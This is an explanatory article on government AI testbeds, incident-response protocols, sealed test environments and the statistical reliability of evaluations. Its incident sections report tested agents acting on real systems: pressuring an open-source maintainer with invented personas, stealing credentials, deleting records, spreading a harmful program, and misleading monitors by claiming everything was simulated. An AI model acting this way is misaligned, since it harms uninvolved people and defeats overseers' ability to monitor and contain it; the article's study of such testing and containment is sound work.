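# Public testbeds and emergency response for AI systems

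## What a public testbed and an emergency protocol are

A public testbed for artificial intelligence (AI) is a facility, run or funded by a government, that scores AI systems on set tasks under controlled conditions. An emergency protocol is an agreed series of steps to follow when an AI system causes harm or breaks the limits its operator set. It specifies who detects the problem, whom they tell, who can stop the system, and who later investigates the cause. Governments have long had both for aircraft, medicines and computer networks. Most of the equivalents for AI are new, and in the United States many are still voluntary.

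A few government bodies do much of this work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not enforce them. A small centre within NIST tests advanced AI models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In American government documents after that date, "super intelligence" or "SI" means AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend federal networks and essential services, such as power and water,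 against attack. In Britain, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models for the government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

### What passes through a testbed

A testbed runs each model through tasks under the same conditions and produces a score that someone uses to make a decision.

NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) is a small example. It opened for evaluations in August 2026, according to the schedule in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes two tracks for participants. Data providers submit an original dataset that no one else can access and a worthwhile task to perform on it, while model providers submit a model. NIST runs the model on the data, scores it, and posts the result under the name of the organisation that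 submitted the model. Anyone who accepts the participation agreement may join.

In the first three tasks, the model is given images and answers in text. One task has 641 trials in which the model helps control quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons. It is scored by mean squared error, which penalizes large mistakes much more than small ones. Another has 10,000 trials on images of human genetic variants and is scored by average error rate. The third has 3,000 trials in which the model must spot public safety events, and is scored by a detection cost function, which weighs missed events against false alarms.

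The data, number of trials and metric stay fixed, so a difference between two scores is evidence of a difference between the models. The data is also kept secret, because a model trained on the answers would score well without having the skill. But NIST cautions, in its pages on AI testing, that the right way to measure a component can depend on where the system is used. A good score on quantum dots is not evidence of how a model behaves when a company gives it access to a payment system.

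The American record is thinnest on the last part of the definition, that somebody acts on the score. By late August 2026, CAISI had published evaluations of the models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment, made jointly with UK AISI, of what the model Kimi K3 could do in cyberattacks. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (Wilson Center, 2026) reviewed this work and found that CAISI was clearly evaluating models, but found no public record of how agencies used the findings when they bought software or protected infrastructure. The Wilson Center partly excuses the gap because the industry itself is unsure what benchmarks are good for. Even if that is so, the evaluations are still closer to research than to a check that any product has to pass.

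The word "sandbox" causes confusion because people use it for two different things. One is an isolated test environment, a computer system cut off from outside systems where testers watch a model run. A testbed may contain one. The other is a regulatory sandbox, a legal scheme in which a regulator lets a company try a product for a limited time under supervision.

### The steps of an emergency protocol

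Suppose a company leaves an AI agent (a model with tools that can act over many steps on its own) to work overnight on a programming task, and the agent starts sending messages to strangers. The response begins with a signal, when a monitoring program, an engineer, or one of the strangers notices the problem. Whoever receives the signal must then report it to someone with the authority to act, and perhaps to a government. The next step is grading, or judging how serious the event is, which determines how many people respond. Containment means stopping the spread by cutting the agent's access or shutting it down. Investigators then use the records to reconstruct what happened and why. In the final step, correction, the company fixes the cause and warns others who run similar systems.

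In practice the steps overlap. An engineer who sees an agent doing damage should not wait for a severity grade before cutting it off. Careless containment can also destroy records that investigators will need.

The closest thing to an official American version appeared in October 2026, when CAISI, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists the stages as prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) notes that the practices are the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the environments in which companies test models. Their main addition to the basic sequence is preparation. Before an incident, a company needs to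 have built a way to shut an agent down quickly and set up an address where outsiders can report problems.

Slides from a NIST workshop in May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish three activities. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge, in all directions, among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular kind of event. Response is what people do about the event. California, New York and the EU now require incident reports, but The Future Society, a nonprofit that works with officials on emergency preparedness, objects that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The group promotes such plans, so it has an interest in saying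 this, but a law can require a company to report an incident without requiring anyone to be ready to respond.

### Incidents, near misses and control incidents

Every protocol needs a rule for when it starts. Broadly, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or crosses a limit set for it, though each law defines the term differently. US agencies refined their wording considerably during 2026.

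In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of AI incident to a NIST workshop in May. In an AI cybersecurity incident, somebody attacks the AI system, for instance by stealing the model or corrupting its training data. In an AI-induced incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm, whether a criminal misuses the system or it fails by itself.

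The October practices introduced a narrower term, "control incident", for when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take those actions. If a stranger plants hidden text on a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies count the action as instructed and treat it as an ordinary security matter. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

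The agencies set this beside the older legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which centres on danger to information or to an information system. There the system is the target. In a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both, and sorting some invented cases by the three definitions shows where they part:

| Event | Cybersecurity incident | AI-induced incident (May draft) | Control incident |
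|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a company's model | Yes | No | No |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak files | Yes | No | No, an attacker directed it |
| A user gets a model's help in making a weapon | Not in itself | Yes, if harm follows | No, a user directed it |
| An agent breaks into another firm's network unasked | Yes, for the other firm | Yes, if harm follows | Yes |
| An agent makes a significant payment its operator had ruled out | Not necessarily | Yes, if harm follows | Yes |

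The May definition requires harm, while the October definition covers an agent that steps outside its limits without hurting anyone, even if it never touches a system beyond the company's own. That suits a protocol meant to give early warning, but the October definition also leaves a good deal to judgment. It sets no threshold for "significant", and an "implicit" policy may not be written down, so a company reluctant to report could argue over either word. The agencies advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list incident severity scores among the areas for future work.

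### What "public" adds

Large companies build private testbeds and write private emergency plans. Calling a testbed or plan public usually implies that taxpayers help fund it, outsiders can take part, and whoever runs it answers to a government and through it to citizens. A testbed or plan can have one of these qualities without the others.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the usual economic argument for common funding to the capacity to absorb and respond to AI failures. A company that keeps a trained response team on standby, slows a release to rehearse for failure, or publishes exactly what it would do in a crisis bears the whole cost, while the benefit spreads to competitors, customers and people who have never used its product. Each company therefore does better by letting the others pay, and together they spend too little. Economists call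 this free-riding, and a good with such widely shared benefits is their standard case for public provision.

Mengesha adds reasons why the problem may be worse than in the textbook. A company bargaining with regulators benefits from vague plans, which gives it a reason not to be precise. Warning indicators need constant upkeep, and without it they become periodic check-ins. Uncertainty also does harm by itself. In laboratory games about climate change, players who all wanted to avoid a disaster stopped contributing once they did not know where the threshold for disaster was, because each expected the others to hold back.

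This argument is theoretical, though experiments on people playing games support it, and it doesn't estimate how much is missing. It also doesn't imply that companies neglect safety altogether. Mengesha credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers for stricter safeguards, but objects that each company's triggers apply only to that company. For testbeds, the case for public money is strongest for shared tests and neutral scoring. Companies have good private reasons to measure whether their models work, since customers care, but much weaker reasons to pay for tests that rivals can also use or for a neutral scorer who may rank them second.

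Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file "if-then" plans before any crisis, so that each could see what the others intend. On this account, full success would need institutions strong enough to check promises and resist capture by the companies or the state.

That condition is hard to take for granted in the United States, because a facility can run on public money and still disclose very little. CAISI's director left in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department (PBS News, 2026, *AP sources*). ABC News's version of the story, *Staff at the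 US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), described a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. The administration has also declined to give key documents about its voluntary AI testing framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

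### The two requests in the 2025 Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, covered both testbeds and emergency response. To improve evaluation, the administration proposed funding testbeds where teams from different organisations could pilot AI in controlled settings, in sectors such as farming, transport and health care (summarised by the law firm McDermott in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*). These pilots are looser than AITE's fixed trials, and some would be closer to supervised use than to a test.

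The other request was for "mature federal capacity" to respond to AI incidents. Its premise was that some systems will fail and that planning should limit the damage to critical services. The administration assigned NIST to work with industry to include AI in standards, response frameworks and the equipment of response teams, including the "fly-away kits" they carry to a site. It also called for an update of CISA's response playbooks to account for AI, as R Street, a think tank, noted in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*.

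Testbeds have advanced further than incident response. The National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, has paid for testbeds in agriculture, transport, disaster response and wireless systems, the Wilson Center found. On incident response, NIST held a workshop for more than 400 people in May 2026 and issued a report on it in November. The remaining work, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), includes updating its general guide to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the duties of a model's developer, the business that deploys it and the user. The Wilson Center counted seven of the plan's 103 recommendations as complete and 54 as partly implemented. It found the most progress where an agency could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. Most of the visible work on incident response has also consisted of producing documents.

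### Why aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have had to solve the same problems and have unusually well-developed answers. Aviation has independent accident investigators and confidential channels for pilots to report near misses. Medicine tests products in stages before approval and collects reports of side effects afterwards. Cybersecurity has standing response teams, and NIST's guidance on handling computer incidents goes back to 1991, according to Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The October practices build directly on that guidance.

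Mengesha also draws on nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness, and finds that such regimes settle in advance who must notify whom and what the terms mean. International health rules set deadlines for passing on signals of an outbreak, and the International Atomic Energy Agency maintains a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so nobody has to negotiate terms during one. Those systems grew over decades, often after disasters. Mengesha doubts that AI governance can safely learn that slowly, which is a reason to borrow from existing systems.

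Practices borrowed from other industries have limits, partly because a single AI model serves many uses at once. A brake assembly does one job, and regulators approve a drug for specific conditions, but a general-purpose model may be drafting letters, writing code for a bank and answering a patient's questions at the same time. Testing one of those uses provides little evidence about the others. A fault can appear in all of them together, and it may be unclear which agency to notify. Shutting the model down would stop the harmless uses along with the harmful ones.

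The other difference is that nobody can recall a downloaded model. An aviation authority can ground a fleet, and a drug maker can recall a batch because it knows where the batch went. A company that runs a model on its own servers can similarly change or withdraw it for every user. But once a developer publishes the parameters of an open-weight model, anyone can keep and run a copy, and the developer has no list of the copies and no way to change or disable them. If a test finds a problem with such a model, the developer can change or withhold it for every user only before release.

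## Sealed test environments and hidden test data

Much depends on the tests a model goes through before its release, and those tests are of little use if the people who train the models see the questions. Agents being tested must also be kept off other people's computers. In July 2026, UK AISI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, each discovered that agents in their tests had been acting on other people's systems, in Anthropic's case as early as April.

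### Why test questions stay secret

Developers train language models on vast collections of text, much of it from the web. A test published online with its answers can easily end up in the training data, a problem testers call contamination.

Take a test of 1,000 items and a model that can truly solve 70% of them. Suppose that 150 of the items (15%) were in its training data, and that it gets all of those right. Of the other 850 it solves 70%, or 595. Its score is 745 out of 1,000, or 74.5%, which is 4.5 points too high. In general, if *p* is the share of items a model can truly solve and *s* is the share it has seen, then

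measured score = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

and the inflation is *s* × (1 − *p*). This assumes that the seen items are about as hard as the rest.

A rival that solves 73% of the questions without having seen any of them would rank below this model despite being better. Contamination also makes models look closer in ability than they are, because weak models gain more from it than strong ones. At a true rate of 40%, the same exposure adds nine points. Anyone who knew *s* could calculate the true rate, but outsiders seldom know what a company trained on, and the company may not have checked whether its training data included test questions.

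Keeping test data secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the answer key for mistakes, as they could with a public test, so they have to trust the tester's labels. Secrecy also protects the test less with repeated use, because a developer who submits twenty versions of a model and keeps the best scorer is slowly fitting the model to the test without having seen a question. If the model stays on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there, where the developer could keep a copy. NIST (2019) avoided this problem in an earlier contest for software that recognises activities in video. Participants handed over working software, and NIST ran it on its own hardware using sequestered data (test material that developers never see).

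### How AITE works

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation applies the same principle to current models. NIST (2026) announced the programme on 27 July and named its Technology Test and Evaluation Division as the organiser. The division acts as a neutral host. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the programme accepts any model that works with its software interface and meets the evaluation criteria. NIST protects the submitted data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for material that is not secret but that agencies must handle carefully. However, NIST's (2026) road map still lists security sufficient for operational data of that kind as a goal for the finished programme. A police department considering lending real footage would want to know how far that work has progressed.

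The road map has four phases but gives no dates. NIST launched with three tests and results from one model. In the initial phase it will add very few tests and models, mainly to practise working with outsiders. It then plans to widen the variety of tasks, increase the number of tests and models, and keep growing as needs change. It eventually aims for a fully automated service with hundreds of tasks. NIST takes models on a first-come, first-served basis. In the early phases it chooses data providers by how easily their test would fit in and how much difference it would make.

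What a number on the leaderboard means depends on how NIST scores each of the three opening tests.

In the quantum test, NIST (2026) shows the model a small patch of a charge stability diagram, which plots how a device's electrical response changes as researchers vary the voltages on it. The model must give the probabilities that the patch contains no dot, a single dot or a double dot. An algorithm based on the physics of the device produced the answer key, and four experts independently inspected the labelled diagrams. Suppose the right answer is a single dot, and the model gives that 70%, no dot 10% and a double dot 20%. The squared errors are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.04, so the mean squared error is about 0.047. Putting 100% on a wrong answer gives an error of 0.667. A model that ignored the picture and gave each option a third would have an error of 0.222 at worst.

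In the genomics test in NIST (2026), a model sees an image of sequencing data and a list of places where a person's DNA supposedly differs from a reference genome. The model must judge whether the whole list is correct. Its score is the average of the miss rate (faulty lists accepted) and the false alarm rate (correct lists rejected). NIST chose images from difficult regions because most of the genome contains no differences to find. The error rates are therefore probably higher than they would be on an ordinary stretch of DNA.

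NIST (2026) took the frames for its public safety test from scripted videos, mostly filmed at a distance. The model receives three frames in order and outputs yes or no for whether they show an emergency. Human annotators supplied the labels, but the specification does not give their rate of agreement. NIST treats a false alarm as 20 times as bad as a miss and assumes that an event is under way in 1% of cases. The 20-to-1 weighting is surprising for emergency work. A dispatcher who considered a missed fire worse than a false alarm could rank the same models in the opposite order.

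Lower scores are better on all three. The table compares an unnamed example model's scores, from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, with those the formulas would give a model that did not use the images.

| Test | Score without looking | Example model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | At most 0.222 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Genome variants | 0.5 | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety events | 1 if normalised, 0.01 if raw | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

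On the quantum and genomics tests, the model did worse than it would have done without a picture. Reversing every answer would have improved its genomics score. The public safety score of 0.069 is harder to interpret, because the results page calls it only a "detection cost function value" and doesn't say whether it is normalised. NIST's specification calls for a normalised cost, on which a model that never raises the alarm scores 1. One false alarm would add at least 0.66, so 0.069 would mean no false alarms and about 7% of events missed, which is very good. If NIST published the raw cost instead, a model that never raises the alarm would score 0.01, and this model did much worse. Publishing the false alarm and miss rates as well would show which cost NIST used.

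The example model is open-source and dates from autumn 2025, so its scores don't show what leading models can do now. NIST dates all three datasets to April 2026, after the model's release, so the model cannot have trained on them, which is one advantage of fresh data.

Participating data providers learn how leading models handle their problem without having to build a test. Model providers learn how their models compare with others on the same data. NIST puts each score on a public leaderboard with a measure of its uncertainty, and updates its general summary at least once a year. Because NIST posts results under the submitter's name, a company that expects to do badly has a reason to stay away, so the results will be more representative of the companies that volunteer than of the whole field. NIST also warns against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks, though it hopes that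 some generalisation will become possible with many more datasets.

### What isolation must achieve when the model can act

AITE's opening tests pose little danger because the model receives images and returns a few words or numbers. Testing an agent is riskier because the agent is given a computer. To learn whether it can break into a network, testers have to let it try, often for many hours and with the developer's filters against misuse switched off. The test environment then has to prevent harm by itself. In October, AISI (2026) set the standard that test environments must stop models from doing harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

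Restricting network access is the most important part of sealing a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organisations that test the company's unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, a cyber test runs in an isolated environment with no internet access. The only outside connection is to the service that runs the model, and the access keys for that service are kept where the agent cannot reach them. Testers verify these conditions before every evaluation.

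Testers should also build a fresh virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) for each run and delete it afterwards, so that nothing one agent leaves on it can help or mislead the next. Deleting the machine does not remove anything an agent has left elsewhere, however. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent in its July test left notes and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

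The logs have to be stored where they will survive after the machine is gone and the agent cannot alter them. They should cover commands and network traffic as well as the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tested monitors that depended on that reasoning and found that they would have missed its most worrying case, because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which misled the monitor.

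Finally, the targets should be imitations, with no live outside system in reach. This takes care because testers like realistic detail, and in one of Anthropic's tests the invented target company happened to share a name with a real one. Anthropic now wants each prompt to state which targets and actions are in scope, and to phrase the limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open, but the statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false. Testers should also confirm that the task can be solved, since an agent given an impossible task often looks for a way around it.

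None of this proves that the environment will contain the model, so Anthropic advises testers to have the model itself try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside another isolated environment. UK AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark for such attempts, in March 2026. A month later it described how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had identified the institute by name from inside one of its isolated environments, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. An agent can thus learn a lot about who is testing it without escaping, which may also help a model to recognise a test.

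### Shared tools and the older cyber ranges

Building all this from scratch is expensive, and UK AISI gives away much of what it has built. In April 2024 it released Inspect, a framework that runs a model through a test, lets it use tools over many steps, and can have another model grade the answers. That November it added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests, and in August 2025 it released a Sandboxing Toolkit for testing agents safely. Inspect Scout and Transect, which UK AISI introduced in October 2026, help people read the long records that agents leave. In June 2026 the institute published parts of its wider research software as an Engineering Playbook. It presented the playbook in Seoul the next month to a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*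 (2026).

Laboratories that use the same open software can repeat each other's tests and find each other's mistakes. But a published test can end up in training data, like anything else on the web. A sensible compromise is to publish the software and some practice questions but keep the questions that decide a ranking hidden.

Cybersecurity researchers had to solve a similar problem two decades earlier. They could not release a computer worm on the internet to watch it spread, and few universities had hundreds of machines to spare. DETER, a shared laboratory that the National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security began funding in the early 2000s, lent researchers isolated machines that they could book and control remotely. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the National Cyber Range a few years later for military work. The range's staff can build a replica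 of a large network, run an exercise on it, and then wipe the equipment for the next user.

UK AISI's cyber ranges use the same idea for AI agents. They are simulated networks in which an agent has to find, for example, a protected piece of data. An agent is harder to contain than a typical worm, which repeats the tricks in its code, because an agent that meets an obstacle tries something else. DETER's users also shared the isolated machines, and one expert staff maintained the isolation. People who download UK AISI's tools get good software but still have to set up the network correctly themselves.

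### UK AISI's test of July 2026

In July 2026 UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. To measure what a capable attacker could do with the models, it had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Both were standard in its cyber testing. On the morning of 28 July its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found that an agent had been trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. They ended every run and isolated the machines involved within an hour of the alert.

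They then identified 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious sequence, the agent invented several people to put pressure on the project's maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but conceded that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on human vigilance.

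The figure of 21% (nine of 43 runs) is not a reliable estimate of the model's usual rate, because most of the actions belonged to one line of activity and some agents built on what others had left. In several runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem to have no legitimate solution. This explains only part of the behavior, because agents acted the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

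The one-hour response was quick, but the hour is counted from the alert. The activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July, and UK AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. The institute stresses that the agents did not escape, since it had opened the connection itself. That distinction matters for judging the software that kept the agents out of the institute's internal systems, and that software worked. But the distinction made no difference to the maintainer, who had never agreed to take part in an experiment.

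### Anthropic's review of its own tests

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for incidents. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and it found three incidents across six runs. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

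All three took place in environments belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that builds and helps run such tests. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. The models gained access to the live systems of three organisations. One model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. In another case, the model published a harmful program that ran on 15 outside systems in roughly an hour. In the third, the model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

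Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the larger number counts runs in which access was possible. A connection may not have been open in all of them, so the rate among runs with an open connection could be higher. The search also missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August and which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, extending far beyond its cyber tests, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that a simpler filter had picked out. It found nothing else as serious. A Claude model's reasoning had misled one of Anthropic's own monitors, which is a good reason to have outsiders read the transcripts too. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for an initial eight weeks.

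Anthropic's explanation changed as well. In July it saw the incidents as more an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it thought it had accepted those statements too readily. It had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, edited to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in simulated versions of the UK test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

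Newer models behave better but still need to be tested in sealed environments. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30% of the time.

### What the two testers changed

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and worked on its defences with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff now have to justify internet access each time, and they monitor tests live. They design each test assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and check that the intended solution works.

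Anthropic paused its cyber tests too. It built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or leave a test environment, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic checked recent tests in its own environments, it found misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a breach outside those environments. It resumed outside testing after asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the new rules. Anthropic has some leverage over these organisations because it decides who gets the models.

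Tighter isolation makes tests less realistic. Real attackers have internet access, and an agent that cannot download its usual tools may score below what it could achieve when used by a criminal. UK AISI hopes to keep most of the realism with fine-grained controls that allow some traffic and block the rest. Anthropic also allows for exceptions in which monitoring partly replaces a closed network. It decides with the tester whether the two of them can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope.

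## How far a test result can be trusted

A model may score 80% in a well-sealed environment, on questions its developer never saw, and still perform worse than expected for a hospital or bank that relied on the score. The result may have been partly luck. A second laboratory might run the same test and get 74%. Even if both laboratories get 80%, the model might behave differently in real use. Solving one of these problems of precision, agreement and prediction does little to solve the others.

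### Precision

The simplest way to estimate the luck in a score is to treat the test items as a random sample of all the questions of that kind that testers could have asked. Suppose a model passes a share *p* of *n* items. The standard error of its pass rate is roughly how far such a score typically falls from the rate the model would achieve on all those questions:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

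A score of 80% on 1,000 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, about 2.5 points, so the plausible range runs from 77.5% to 82.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. On a test of 100 items, the margin at 80% is nearly 8 points.

A comparison between two models is usually more precise when both answer the same questions. Suppose one scores 82% and the other 80%. If they had answered separate sets of 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.4 points, and the lead could easily be luck. If they had answered the same 1,000 questions, only the questions that one model passed and the other failed would affect the difference. If the better model alone passed 4% of the questions and the weaker one alone passed 2%, the margin of error would be about 1.5 points, and the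 lead would probably be real. Outsiders can check this only if the tester publishes each model's result on every question.

Language models add another source of luck because they often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Running each item several times averages out that inconsistency, but not the luck in which items the testers chose. In the example, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16. Suppose 0.10 of that comes from some items being harder than others and 0.06 from the model's inconsistency. With five runs per item, the 0.06 falls to 0.012 and the margin falls from 2.5 points to 2.1. Even unlimited runs would leave it at about 2.0. A tester who counted the 5,000 answers as 5,000 separate items would report a margin of 1.1 points, about half what it should be.

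Related items widen the margin. Tests often include several questions about one document, and a model that misreads the document may get them all wrong. If the 1,000 items come in groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, they give only as much information as 333 independent items, and the margin grows to 4.3 points. The simple formula gives a margin of about 12 points for the nine runs in 43 from UK AISI's July 2026 test, but those runs were not independent either, so the real uncertainty is larger.

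NIST has proposed a more thorough method in its report AI 800-3. It uses generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate each AI model's ability and each test item's difficulty together. NIST tried the method on results from 22 models on three common benchmarks, and in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

The rule for combining repeated runs also changes what a score means. A model with an 80% chance of success on each attempt will pass almost every item if one success in five attempts counts as a pass, but only about a third of them if all five attempts must succeed. The lenient rule suits a study of attackers, who can keep trying, and the strict one suits a company that needs an agent to pay its invoices correctly every time.

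### NIST's draft guidance

NIST's draft guidance AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, in which software or another model grades the answers. CAISI released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The practices are voluntary. When an international network of testing institutes built on AI 800-2 that July, it still cited the initial draft.

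Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, summarises what the centre wants from testers. They should first write down what ability they mean to measure and how the result will be used, then record whether the benchmark measures that ability directly or only a proxy for it. The procedure should allow fair comparison between models, resemble real use and keep costs under control. Testers should consider internet access carefully, because a model with a browser may look up the answers. Their reports should include standard errors or confidence intervals and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

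According to CAISI, benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, checkable and stable over time, and less well when tasks are subjective, keep changing or involve people working alongside the model. Much of what companies want agents to do falls into the second group. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on its researchers' own work on the reliability of agents.

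CAISI also hopes that people who buy AI systems will use the guidance. A buyer could ask a vendor for the margin of error and the purpose of the test, and be suspicious of a percentage given without them. But as long as the practices are voluntary, a vendor can decline to answer.

### Agreement between laboratories

Two laboratories can follow the same guidance and still get different scores for the same model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), the group of government institutes that met in Seoul in July 2026, has worked on this problem and has run at least three joint tests. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

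In a November 2024 pilot, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested one model, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. They ran it on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and documented their methods so that they could see how differences in method affected the results. They then had to debug code and analyse the results jointly before they could discuss their findings.

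Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) describes how members tested two open-weight models in ten languages and compared automated grading with human grading. Safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and automated and human grades sometimes differed. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about a model because they tested it in different languages, or because they graded identical answers differently.

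The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the exercise's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). AISI's list of participants includes every member of the network except the United States. Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because the result also depends on the agent's tools and environment.

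All three studies were mainly about testing methods. The lessons from the pilot, for instance, are about how to run such tests, not how well the model did. They are useful to testers, but a buyer can't use them to work out how many points a score might change if a different laboratory ran the test.

At a 2025 meeting in San Diego, the network's members agreed that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They did not agree on how much testers should disclose. AISI reports that Canada's institute has since argued for being as open as possible while withholding material such as dangerous biological or cyber datasets. Withholding such material is sensible, but it means that outside laboratories often can't repeat the tests that matter most for safety.

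In July 2026 the network published its first guidance for outside organisations that test models, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It separates how a model produces answers from how testers grade them. Grading should always follow the same rules, but how far to standardise the prompts depends on the test's purpose, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do.

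Several of the practices deal with causes of disagreement between results that a final score would not show. Models with the same name may differ materially in ability between hosting companies, for instance because one company stores the parameters less precisely to save memory. Some randomness remains even when testers set a model to choose its most likely words. Letting a model reason for longer generally raises both its score and the cost of the test. NAAIMES therefore wants testers to keep full logs and to record the model's version, the company hosting it and all the settings. It also wants them to check a sample of the grades against human judgement when one model grades another.

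Testers should also avoid adjusting their prompts on the same items that produce the final score, which NAAIMES considers one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. A smaller final test gives a less precise score. If only 250 of 1,000 items remain for it, the margin of error for a score of 80% doubles to about 5 points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, however, since a large benchmark does not need so many items for tuning.

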